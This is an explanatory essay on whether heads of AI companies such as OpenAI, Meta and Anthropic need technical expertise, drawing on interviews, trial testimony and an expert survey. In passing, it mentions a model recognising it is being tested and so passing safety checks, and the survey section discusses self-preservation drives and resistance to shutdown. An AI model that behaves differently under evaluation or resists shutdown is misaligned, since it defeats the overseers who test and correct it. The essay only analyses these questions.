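# Whether AI company leaders need technical expertise

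## Technical expertise and the leaders of AI companies in 2026

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Their leaders have very different backgrounds. Some hold doctorates in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. Others became known for their work in start-up investment, social media or rockets.

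People disagree about how much technical expertise matters in the leader of an AI company. Some hold that a leader must know the science to make sound decisions about research and safety. Others think that good judgement and good advisers are enough. Still others care more about whether leaders are honest and whether outsiders can check what they do. The question is hard partly because "technical" expertise can mean several things, and a leader may have one kind and lack the rest. Which kind a leader needs depends on the job.

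### What the head of an AI company decides

Training a frontier model occupies a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months, and no company has enough chips to try everything its researchers propose. Choosing which research to back therefore largely means deciding how to divide computing power. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described one such choice in a July 2026 interview, which *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) summarises in Chinese. OpenAI had closed its video generator, Sora. Altman said that nothing was wrong with Sora, but that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, mattered more. He said OpenAI had made the same kind of choice when it gave up robotics to start on GPT-3, an earlier language model. He also admitted that OpenAI had badly underestimated how much computing power it would need.

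Choices like these are forecasts that depend partly on the science, such as whether a method will keep improving with more chips, and partly on what customers will pay for and what rivals are doing. It is hard to say how much the decision on Sora depended on the science, if it did at all.

Wrong forecasts can be very expensive for AI companies. Meta expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the $72.2 billion of the year before, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recalled on a podcast that when he discussed an outlay of $100 billion or $200 billion with Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI laboratory, he asked him, "you sure this is going to work?" Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, pressed Wang on the same point and told him that failure would be very bad financially. Both executives were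 asking Wang for a technical judgement on perhaps the largest bet in the company's history.

After Meta's Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception in April 2025, Zuckerberg began looking for advice and had to decide whom to ask. Witman describes a call of about 44 minutes between Zuckerberg and Wang, who sent a long memo two days later on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Wang's first principle was that a small team of exceptional people beats a large one. Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team from scratch and wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their laboratories. This kind of hiring is mostly a judgement about people, but somebody still has to know who the best researchers are.

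An AI company has to decide whether to release a model, when, and with what safeguards. Before release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and someone has to judge whether the results are good enough. Many companies have a safety framework, a set of written rules on which risks to test for and what safeguards to require. These frameworks differ on who approves a release. Even a chief executive who does not sign the approval will usually have chosen the people who do, and will have a large say in their timetable.

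Leaders also have to decide whether to pause a training run, which would leave the company paying for idle chips while its rivals carry on. Altman nonetheless maintains, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that safety and not business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves. That principle does not settle which test results or odd behaviour are serious enough to stop for. The warning signs may be ambiguous, and the people who understand them best may disagree.

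### Four kinds of technical expertise

Most people who ask whether a leader is technical mean whether the leader can code. Coding experience is relevant to decisions such as whether to let AI agents change the company's own programs without a person reading each change, because anyone who has maintained a large program knows that code can pass all its tests and still be wrong. But coding may be the kind of expertise a leader can most easily do without. *'Revenge Of The Idea Guys'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Altman told Axios that people who understand their customers can now build businesses without coding skills and leave the technical work to AI tools. Altman sells such tools, and he was talking about start-ups in general, so his claim is harder to apply to a company whose product is the AI itself.

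Engineering here means designing and running very large data centres, their power supply, and the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one model. A leader draws on it when deciding whether to commit to a new site or believe a promised completion date. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and its AI business xAI, said in September 2026 that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet, Fortune reported. His years of building factories are relevant to that work, but much less so to choosing a training method.

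A typical decision in machine-learning research, the invention and testing of new ways to train models, is whether an early result deserves a large share of the chips. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives an example in *An Alien Mind* (2026). In mid-2023, a project named RLSlow produced the first results that made him and his colleagues confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Three years later, such models were a growing part of the economy. Many promising results fail at a larger scale, and the case for research experience is that it gives a person some sense of which ones will work.

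Safety research studies how models come to behave in ways their makers did not intend, and whether anyone would notice. A model that passes every test before release may be safe, but it may also have recognised that it was being tested, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability. Deciding whether the results justify release takes some understanding of how such tests fail. A good programmer can lack that understanding completely, as can a researcher who has spent a career making models more capable.

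People also hold expertise in different degrees, which the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have named. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. A chief executive who has trained models and published the results has it. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to do the work. A chief executive who has never trained a model has this kind if they can question the chief scientist for an hour and notice a weak answer. Referred expertise is experience in one technical field that helps a person manage another. Musk's claim to manage AI researchers would rest, at least at first, on his experience with rockets and cars.

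Given these distinctions, "can the chief executive code?" is a rather poor question, because it concerns contributory expertise in coding, the kind of technical work that seems least connected with the decisions above. The press took up a similar question in 2026.

### How the question became public

On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which was mainly about his trustworthiness. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) was mostly about memos in which OpenAI staff had gathered allegations of deception. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast in which the two writers discussed their article, concentrated on possible fraud, safety and national security rather than Altman's technical knowledge.

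TelecomLive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s coworkers say he lacks experience* contains the sentences that other outlets picked up. The magazine reported that, according to many people around Altman, "he lacks extensive expertise in coding or machine learning", and that several engineers remembered him misusing or confusing basic technical terms. The headline of Wilkins's *Sam Altman’s Coworkers Say He Can Barely Code* is a stronger claim, since someone can lack extensive expertise and still know quite a lot. IBTimes UK's *Selling Blind* went further, with a headline that Altman had no clue how the technology works.

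The claim that Altman confused technical terms came from a substantial investigation, which IBTimes UK noted took 18 months and drew on more than 100 interviews. But the engineers are unnamed, and neither Wilkins nor IBTimes UK gives an example of a term he confused. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether he misspoke or misunderstood something in a way that would lead to a bad decision. Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, did speak under his own name, but he criticized Altman's conduct rather than his knowledge, saying that Altman sets up constraints on himself and later removes them. Republic World's *Inside OpenAI* added that the doubts were not universal within the company and that many people still regarded Altman as a highly capable leader.

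Altman replied on 10 April in a blog post, written hours after someone threw a petrol bomb at his house. He called the article "incendiary", said he was averse to conflict, and apologised to people he had hurt. The long extracts in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* cover his beliefs about AI, his quarrel with OpenAI's former board and his dispute with Musk, but not coding or machine learning, so they don't address the engineers' point. Neither TheWrap nor IBTimes UK carried a reply from OpenAI on the matter.

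A month later, a similar accusation against Musk came up in court. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into its first years, had sued, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned it toward profit without his knowledge. *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk had called a forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. According to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, Brockman granted that Musk knew rockets and electric cars but said "he did not and I believe does not know AI". Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, also doubted that Musk would spend the time needed to become good at it.

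This is better evidence than the April reports in some respects. Brockman spoke under oath and in his own name, and he described a particular incident in which, he said, Musk saw a working early model and missed its promise. But he was also a defendant with a great deal of money at stake, describing his opponent's behaviour from almost a decade earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former board members criticised Altman's honesty in the same week's hearings. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case did not depend on what Musk knows about AI.

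Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had been willing to accept Musk as chief executive with a majority stake, but refused to give him "unilateral total control". Musk was the main donor at the time, so they had reasons to accommodate him. Still, they were prepared to let him run the company even though they thought he did not understand the technology, provided that others could overrule him.

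### Who leads the companies

The leaders of OpenAI, Meta's AI work and SpaceX all came from outside AI research. Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive on 1 December 2026 (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*). He had previously been president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups. He says that job prepared him to handle competing demands and to accept that "we won't get every decision right" (Sataua, 2026, *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*). Wang was Meta's chief AI officer on 23 November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*), and Musk led SpaceX as of May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*).

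| Company | Leader | Studied and did before | Post reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Left Stanford's computer science programme after two years; president of Y Combinator | Moore, December 2026 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Left Harvard; founded Facebook | Witman, October 2026 |
| Meta (AI) | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; cofounded Scale AI, which supplies training data | Lichtenberg, November 2026 |
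| SpaceX/xAI | Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | Degrees in physics and economics; runs Tesla; cofounded OpenAI | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, May 2026 |

Each of these leaders has worked closely with researchers. Altman has Pachocki, who worked on the early reasoning models. Between Zuckerberg and Meta's researchers is Wang, who built a data company and also did not come up through research. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has criticised that background. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reported that Meta appointed Dawn Song, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley, as vice president of AI research in June 2026. Musk started xAI in 2023 with a team he recruited largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI.

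Researchers founded most of the other leading companies. Dario Amodei, who has a doctorate from Princeton, led research at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic with colleagues in 2021. Demis Hassabis earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before he cofounded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in 2010. Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the modern boom in neural networks, was OpenAI's chief scientist before he cofounded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral was a researcher at DeepMind, and Yang Zhilin of the Chinese company Moonshot wrote influential papers on language models during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Some of these founders may no longer hold the same posts in December 2026.

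The leaders of DeepSeek and Microsoft AI fit neither group neatly. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023, studied electronic engineering and then ran a hedge fund that traded by algorithm, so he came to AI with expertise in related technical fields. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft put in charge of its new AI division in 2024, left Oxford without a degree and has never worked as a researcher. But he cofounded DeepMind with Hassabis and had worked alongside AI researchers for more than a decade before joining Microsoft.

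## The case that leaders must know the science themselves

Altman has Pachocki to advise him on research, and Zuckerberg has Wang. People who think a leader must know the science doubt that advisers are enough, because a leader who doesn't understand the work may be unable to judge their advice. They also argue that research depends on know-how that only researchers have, that researchers choose better problems, and that scientists feel more responsible for what they build. These claims are separate, so someone could accept that a leader must be able to judge advice and still doubt that scientists are more responsible than others.

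### Telling good advice from bad

*My First BillG Review* (2006), a post on Joel Spolsky's blog Joel on Software, describes a leader checking a subordinate's work. Spolsky, a programmer who later ran the website Stack Overflow, joined Microsoft in 1991 to work on the spreadsheet program Excel. He wrote a specification of about 500 pages for letting users program it in the language Basic. Bill Gates, who then ran the company, reviewed every major feature himself. He received the specification about a day before the meeting in June 1992 and arrived with notes in the margins of every page.

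Gates's questions got harder until he asked whether anyone had made sure that Basic's date and time functions would work the same way as Excel's. Spolsky said they would, except in January and February 1900. He had found out the day before that Excel wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year so that it could read files from a rival program, Lotus 1-2-3. Basic's designers had started their calendar a day earlier to compensate. Gates told him "good work" and left. Someone explained to Spolsky afterwards that Gates had wanted to see whether he had the specification under control, rather than to review it, and that Gates habitually asked harder and harder questions until the other person ran out of answers.

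In Spolsky's account, Gates used his knowledge mainly to decide whom to trust. Spolsky says Gates "didn't meddle in software if he trusted the people" working on it, but that nobody could bluff him because he was a programmer. A colleague joked that Jim Manzi, the businessman who ran Lotus, would have asked what a date function was. Spolsky compares non-programmers who run software companies to people who try to surf without knowing how, and who keep falling off even if they have "great advisors standing on the shore". Schutta (2006), another programmer, quoted the comparison in *Who Should Run Software Companies?* and added "Amen".

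An episode at Meta suggests how the argument might apply to AI. LeCun told the Financial Times that the published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, so the scores did not all come from one model. Zuckerberg was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. A leader who had published benchmark results might have known to ask whether one model had produced them all. But LeCun does not say whether Zuckerberg asked, or whether the team would have answered honestly.

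Spolsky's own evidence is rather thin. He compares one successful technical leader, Gates, with two businessmen he thinks failed, Manzi and John Sculley, who went from Pepsi to Apple. He was a programmer running a software company when he wrote the post, so the conclusion suited him. He also concedes that "some shady ethical decisions" at Microsoft, which Gates's command of detail evidently did not prevent, led to its long fight with the US government.

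It is also unclear how much a leader needs to know to do what Gates did. He had to ask a precise question and recognise a precise answer, which takes only interactional expertise, not the ability to write the specification. Spolsky would probably reply that Gates could do this only because he was a programmer. Spolsky may be right, since few people who have never written software would think to worry about date functions.

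Even a leader who has done the work will have done only a little of it. Philip Greenspun, writing on how to manage software engineers, points out that whoever built a part of a system knows it better than any manager, even one who is a great engineer, which makes it hard for the manager to argue with them on technical grounds. The problem must be worse at an AI company, where one person may know about chips, another about training data and a third about tests for dangerous abilities. A chief executive with a doctorate in machine learning still has to take most of what these specialists say on trust. The doctorate helps the executive question them, but probably less than the surfing comparison suggests.

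### What researchers know from practice

Much of what researchers know is tacit knowledge, which is gained through practice and hard to put into words. An experienced researcher may sense whether a disappointing result comes from a wrong idea or a bug in the code, and how long to leave a colleague alone with a problem. If people can learn this only by doing research, an adviser cannot pass it on in a memo, and a leader who lacks it will manage researchers badly even with excellent advice.

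LeCun made a similar argument against Wang in the same interview, published in January 2026 as LeCun was leaving Meta after more than a decade. Meta had hired Wang in June 2025 and put him above LeCun. LeCun granted that Wang "learns fast" and "knows what he doesn't know". But he said Wang had no experience of research or "how you practice research", and did not know "what would be attractive or repulsive to a researcher" (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*).

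That last point matters commercially because the best researchers can easily find work elsewhere. Meta had offered some of them as much as $100 million, and LeCun said the future would show whether that was a good idea. He also said that nobody tells a researcher what to do, and certainly not a researcher like him. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) reported that he expected more departures. His own departure is some evidence for his view.

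LeCun is not a neutral witness, though. He had just begun working under a man less than half his age. He also believes that large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he described Wang's recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on...* that by March LeCun had raised $1 billion for a company built on a different approach. If Wang succeeds with language models, LeCun's scientific position and his investment will both look worse.

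Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) treated this disagreement as central to the quarrel. It argued, against LeCun, that Meta has to become good at scaling language models whether or not they lead to superintelligence, because every large technology company now needs them. If that is right, Wang's job may call for engineering, data and recruitment more than for the exploratory research that LeCun does. Wang knew at least the data side well, because his previous company supplied training data.

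LeCun chose not to run his own company, telling the Financial Times that he was "too disorganized for this, and also too old". He is executive chairman, and the chief executive is Alex LeBrun, an entrepreneur who had worked under him at Meta. The founders divided the work so that LeCun could concentrate on the long-term scientific direction, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*.

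LeCun's complaint therefore seems to support only the claim that somebody who has practised research should have real authority over it, and that person need not be the chief executive. Meta's appointment of Dawn Song as vice president of AI research might partly meet the objection, if she has that authority. In any case, the work Meta's laboratory has produced under Wang is a better test of him than his former subordinate's opinion.

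### Choosing which problems to work on

On a panel in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic and Google were both led by researchers who focused on the models and let hard scientific problems guide them. He said such companies are the ones "that are going to succeed going forward", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Hassabis answered "Very much, yes" in the version published by Gee (2026) in *Letters #314/315*.

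Amodei did not explain why researchers would choose better. One plausible reason is that they can see which problem, once solved, would make many others easier, while a businessperson is more likely to follow whatever is selling. LeCun's account of Meta fits this explanation. He says that his researchers had many new ideas the product teams should have adopted, but that those teams preferred what was safe and proven. Companies that do this, he says, fall behind.

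The context makes the remark less impressive. The moderator had asked Amodei whether a company without a rich parent company could keep raising money for long enough. He first cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown roughly tenfold a year to about $10 billion in 2025, and then turned to leadership. Anthropic was seeking investment at the time, so he was in effect telling investors why they should back his company. He also qualified the claim, saying that researchers led the companies "or the research part of the company". The qualification matters for Google, where Hassabis runs the AI laboratory but not the whole company.

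Romero (2026), in *How the Businessmen Lost the AI Race*, wrote that same week that scientists had taken the lead. But the moderator had reminded the panel that only a year earlier many people thought Google DeepMind was lagging behind OpenAI. Hassabis was in charge then too, so his scientific background cannot by itself explain why the laboratory fell behind and then caught up. He attributed the recovery to bringing Google's research together and restoring "the intensity and focus" of a start-up, which sounds more like management than science.

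OpenAI's early history also poses a problem for Amodei's claim. The company bet heavily on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models keep getting more capable as their makers add computing power and data. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that OpenAI's leadership was on board with it when "many people inside and outside were not". That leadership included Altman, who is not a researcher, and Sutskever, who is, so the episode may only show that Altman listened to the right researcher. Still, many of those who doubted the idea must have been researchers too.

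Researchers who run AI companies disagree about whether language models can lead to superintelligence. Amodei has built Anthropic on language models, while LeCun's company is training models on video and spatial data because he thinks language models cannot get there. Both men know the science extremely well, and they have staked billions of dollars on opposite answers. Research experience may improve a leader's odds of choosing well, but an experienced researcher can still easily be wrong.

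### Whether scientists feel more responsible

Amodei made a different argument to The Wall Street Journal during the same visit to Davos. He said that some AI companies are led by people with a scientific background and others by people from the generation of entrepreneurs who built social media. According to the transcript Chiang published in *Read With Me*, he said scientists have a long tradition of thinking about the effects of the technology they build and "not ducking responsibility" for it. In his view, they go into science to create something for the world, so they worry when it might go wrong. He thought social-media entrepreneurs had different motives and had dealt with consumers in a way that "you might say manipulated" them.

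This is an argument about character. If Amodei is right, a course in machine learning would not make Zuckerberg more responsible, and someone who took up AI research for the money might be no more responsible than he is. Amodei spoke of the "selection effects" that had operated on entrepreneurs, presumably meaning that success in social media favoured a certain kind of person. A research career would then be a sign that a person probably has good motives. A board that cared about motives could look for better signs, such as how a candidate had behaved when safety measures were expensive.

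The sign may not be very reliable, either. A technical team prepared the misleading Llama 4 results at Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, although he says he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models by then. Amodei is also comparing his own profession favourably with that of his competitors.

He also gave reasons to think that motives are not all that matters. Asked whether competition had compromised Anthropic's principles, he pointed to its decision to sell to businesses instead of consumers, which meant it didn't need to keep a billion free users hooked. "It's very hard to fight your own business incentives," he said, and easier to choose a business where there is less to fight. A generalist could also have made that commercial decision.

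On the panel, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. When the moderator suggested that he just slow down, Amodei replied that he could not, because rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out. Both scientists said they wanted to go more slowly, yet neither was doing so, which suggests that a sense of responsibility does little to slow a leader down while rivals keep going.

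### Do machine-learning researchers judge AI risk better?

People often assume that those who build AI best understand its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested part of this assumption by asking AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics.

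One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal is. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Another idea was scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Field also asked about terms from ordinary machine learning.

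| Term | Field | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Safety | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Safety | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% |

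The experts knew less about safety than about machine learning. But this comparison calls for some caution, because more than 40% were also unfamiliar with the specialised machine learning terms in the last two rows. Some of the gap may reflect vocabulary. A researcher could worry about models resisting shutdown without knowing the technical term for it, and 51% of the experts agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI.

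Field found that people who knew the safety terms were more worried about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some experts are sceptical of the danger because they have not read the research. That may be true of some, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

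In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned each person to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Although a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field, the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

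The sample has other problems. Only about one in ten people replied, and those with strong feelings about safety may have been more likely to reply. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, roughly ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship where Field did the work. They knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Field did not survey executives or the general public, so he cannot say whether machine-learning researchers know more about safety than people outside machine learning. They very likely do, but his results make it doubtful that a career in machine learning is enough to teach someone about safety.

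The survey gives Amodei some support on responsibility, since 77% of the experts agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Many researchers apparently believe they have a duty to think about the danger, even though they don't believe it is large.

Forecasts of how fast AI improves can already be checked, unlike claims about catastrophe. These forecasts matter for safety because a company that expects slow progress will prepare its safeguards too late. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two difficult benchmarks. The scores rose faster than they expected, and did so again in a second contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters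 did. In mid-2022, months before ChatGPT came out, experts in another survey thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay.

Experts have since brought forward their forecasts for human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date moved from 2061, in a survey reported in 2018, to 2047, in one from 2023. It leaves open whether they were learning from the evidence or repeating an old habit of predicting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years.

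In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared the forecasts of experts with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, so the experts' knowledge made little visible difference. The comparison is loose because the panel's experts include economists and policy specialists, and the superforecasters may well have relied on what AI researchers had written, which is roughly what a generalist leader with good advisers does.

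These are averages, and the people who might run an AI company are not typical. Some researchers did foresee rapid progress, including those at OpenAI who backed scaling. But the most eminent researchers disagree with one another at least as sharply as survey respondents do. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, thinks intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has said publicly for years that there is a substantial probability of an AI takeover. LeCun has put the chance of catastrophe below 1%, as Field notes, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, takes the risks seriously but complains that at the height of public worry in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top".

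LeCun himself has said that researchers' authority has limits, at least on jobs. Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In May 2026 LeCun called such warnings from chief executives "extremely destructive" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). He had already written that Amodei knew "absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect employment. According to Capacity, he told people not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or himself on the subject, and to ask economists instead. Safety is closer to machine learning than employment is, but it also depends on things machine-learning research does not teach, such as how criminals might use a model or how organisations fail under pressure.

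Technical knowledge can still be useful for safety despite this disagreement. Everyone with sound views on AI risk may well know a fair amount about how models work, but many people who know just as much may have unsound views. A company that insisted on a researcher as chief executive could therefore hire someone who agreed with LeCun about the danger or someone who agreed with Christiano, and the two would make very different release decisions. Its board would still have to ask candidates what they knew about how safety tests fail and what evidence would persuade them to hold a model back.

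## The case that judgement and good advisers are enough

Even scientists who run AI companies spend much of their time on work that has little to do with science. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Dario Amodei spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time keeping Anthropic's culture healthy. Fore (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff* that he has also had to handle high-stakes negotiations with the Pentagon over AI safety.

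Some people think an AI company can be led by a generalist, meaning someone whose experience is in management, business, law or policy. They argue that the head of an AI company mostly hires people, raises money, sets priorities, settles disputes and deals with governments. In their view, those tasks call for judgement, and the leader can leave scientific questions to scientists.

Defenders of this view can add that much of what an AI company's leaders need to know lies outside machine learning. A chief executive who has done machine learning research relies on advisers about biological weapons, copyright or export controls, just as a generalist would. If good advice is enough on those subjects, it may be enough on machine learning too.

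The obvious reply is that machine learning is what the company sells, so more of its decisions depend on that field than on any other. The time a leader spends on something is also a poor guide to its importance. A chief executive might decide in one afternoon which training method gets most of the chips, and that decision could matter more than months of work on the company's culture.

### Daniela Amodei and the division of labour

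Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and the cofounder and president of Anthropic, is probably the generalist who has risen furthest at a company led by scientists. She described her career in an interview at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June. She graduated in 2009 with "a literature degree and no skills". She worked in global health, on a political campaign and on Capitol Hill, and then spent almost six years at Stripe, a payments company that had about 40 people when she arrived. She joined OpenAI in 2018.

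When the interviewer asked how she had learned to talk about neural networks and scaling laws, she said that working with engineers at Stripe and growing up with a physicist for a brother had taught her not to be afraid of technology. After that, she "just kept asking questions until I felt like I could understand it", and her colleagues were patient enough to answer. She thinks anybody can learn the basics, although the jargon may be overwhelming at first. She is describing how a person acquires interactional expertise. She does not claim contributory expertise, and says she certainly could not have trained GPT-2 or GPT-3.

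She also put her success down to "knowing my lane, and their lane", and to understanding her comparative advantage. That idea, which comes from the economics of trade, implies that a company can gain by having a generalist manage it even when its best scientist would do the job better. Suppose a scientist can do ten units of research or two units of management in a week, a generalist can do one unit of either, and the company needs one unit of management a week. If the scientist manages, that takes half the scientist's week, and the company gets six units of research, five from the scientist and one from the generalist. If the generalist manages, the scientist can spend the whole week on research, and the company gets ten.

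The calculation assumes that research and management are separate jobs, but some of the most important decisions, such as how to divide chips between projects, involve both. If the generalist divides the chips badly, the scientist's ten units may go into a project that was never going to work.

Anthropic gives most decisions of that sort to the scientist, Dario Amodei. He sets vision, strategy, research and policy, while his sister Daniela runs daily operations and the commercial side, according to Hinchliffe (2025), in *What to know about Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei*. Dario manages only his chief of staff, and every other senior leader reports to Daniela. The company had 2,300 employees at the end of 2025. Dario calls this arrangement "incredibly freeing", Fore reported. Daniela also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed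 before selling shares to the public.

Her record also bears on LeCun's complaint that Wang, who had never done research, could not know what attracts or repels researchers. She told the Stanford audience that at OpenAI she and Dario had managed all of their future co-founders, most of whom had reported to both siblings. Those people then chose to start a company with her. They may have looked to Dario for scientific direction and to her for everything else, but her background in literature evidently did not deter them from working with her again.

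Daniela Amodei's example is much weaker evidence that a generalist can do without scientists at the top. She describes her five co-founders besides her brother as "all engineers, or researchers". One of them, Jack Clark, actually came from journalism and policy, but most of the group could build a model themselves. The seven founders also share control of 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Nobody has seen her run Anthropic without a scientist in charge of the research, so her success is better evidence for a mixed team than for a generalist chief executive.

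The way she learned may also be hard to copy. She had years to ask questions at OpenAI, then a fairly small laboratory, before she had her own company to run. A business executive appointed to lead an AI company today would have to make large decisions within weeks, and staff might be less frank with a new chief executive than with a colleague who was plainly trying to learn. She also had some reason to be encouraging, since her interviewer, a business student, said that many classmates saw their lack of a technical background as the main obstacle to leading in AI.

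### Altman's account of his own job

Altman is a better test of the generalist case because he is chief executive and did not come up through research, though he is not a complete outsider. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, he told the analyst Ben Thompson that he had learned to program as a child and had worked in an AI laboratory as an undergraduate, when "nothing was working". He said he had wanted to run a research laboratory to work out how to build artificial general intelligence, and had not expected to run a giant consumer business.

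Altman's account of ChatGPT's release is probably the best evidence in the interview for a generalist's judgement. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and planned to release it as a chatbot. By then the staff were used to GPT-4 and no longer thought much of the older GPT-3.5. Altman and a few others thought the public would find GPT-4 and a chat interface too startling together, and wanted to release the interface first with GPT-3.5. He had also noticed that young people spend much of their time texting. Most of his colleagues thought the product would not be very good. "So finally I just said, 'Let's do it,'" he recalled.

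If Altman's memory is accurate, the people who knew the models best misjudged the public because they had seen something better. He guessed right, although he admits nobody foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. After the release, traffic rose to a new peak each day and fell each night, when his colleagues would decide the excitement was over. By the fifth day he thought he knew what was coming, because he had watched Reddit, Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe grow in a similar way while at Y Combinator. Thompson doubted that Altman could have seen this often, since very few companies grow like that, and Altman conceded he might not have seen anything on the same scale.

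This is Altman's own account of his greatest success, given more than two years later. It also concerns what customers would want, and one would expect a former start-up investor to be good at judging that. It is weak evidence of how well he would judge a new training method or the results of a safety test.

Altman also has not always divided the work according to comparative advantage. In March 2025 he put Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, in charge of OpenAI's business and daily operations so that Altman could focus on research and product, Fortune (2025) reported. He handed over much of what he knew best and kept research, which others at OpenAI knew better. But he also gave Mark Chen, the chief research officer, a larger role at the same time, and choosing products may be one of Altman's strengths.

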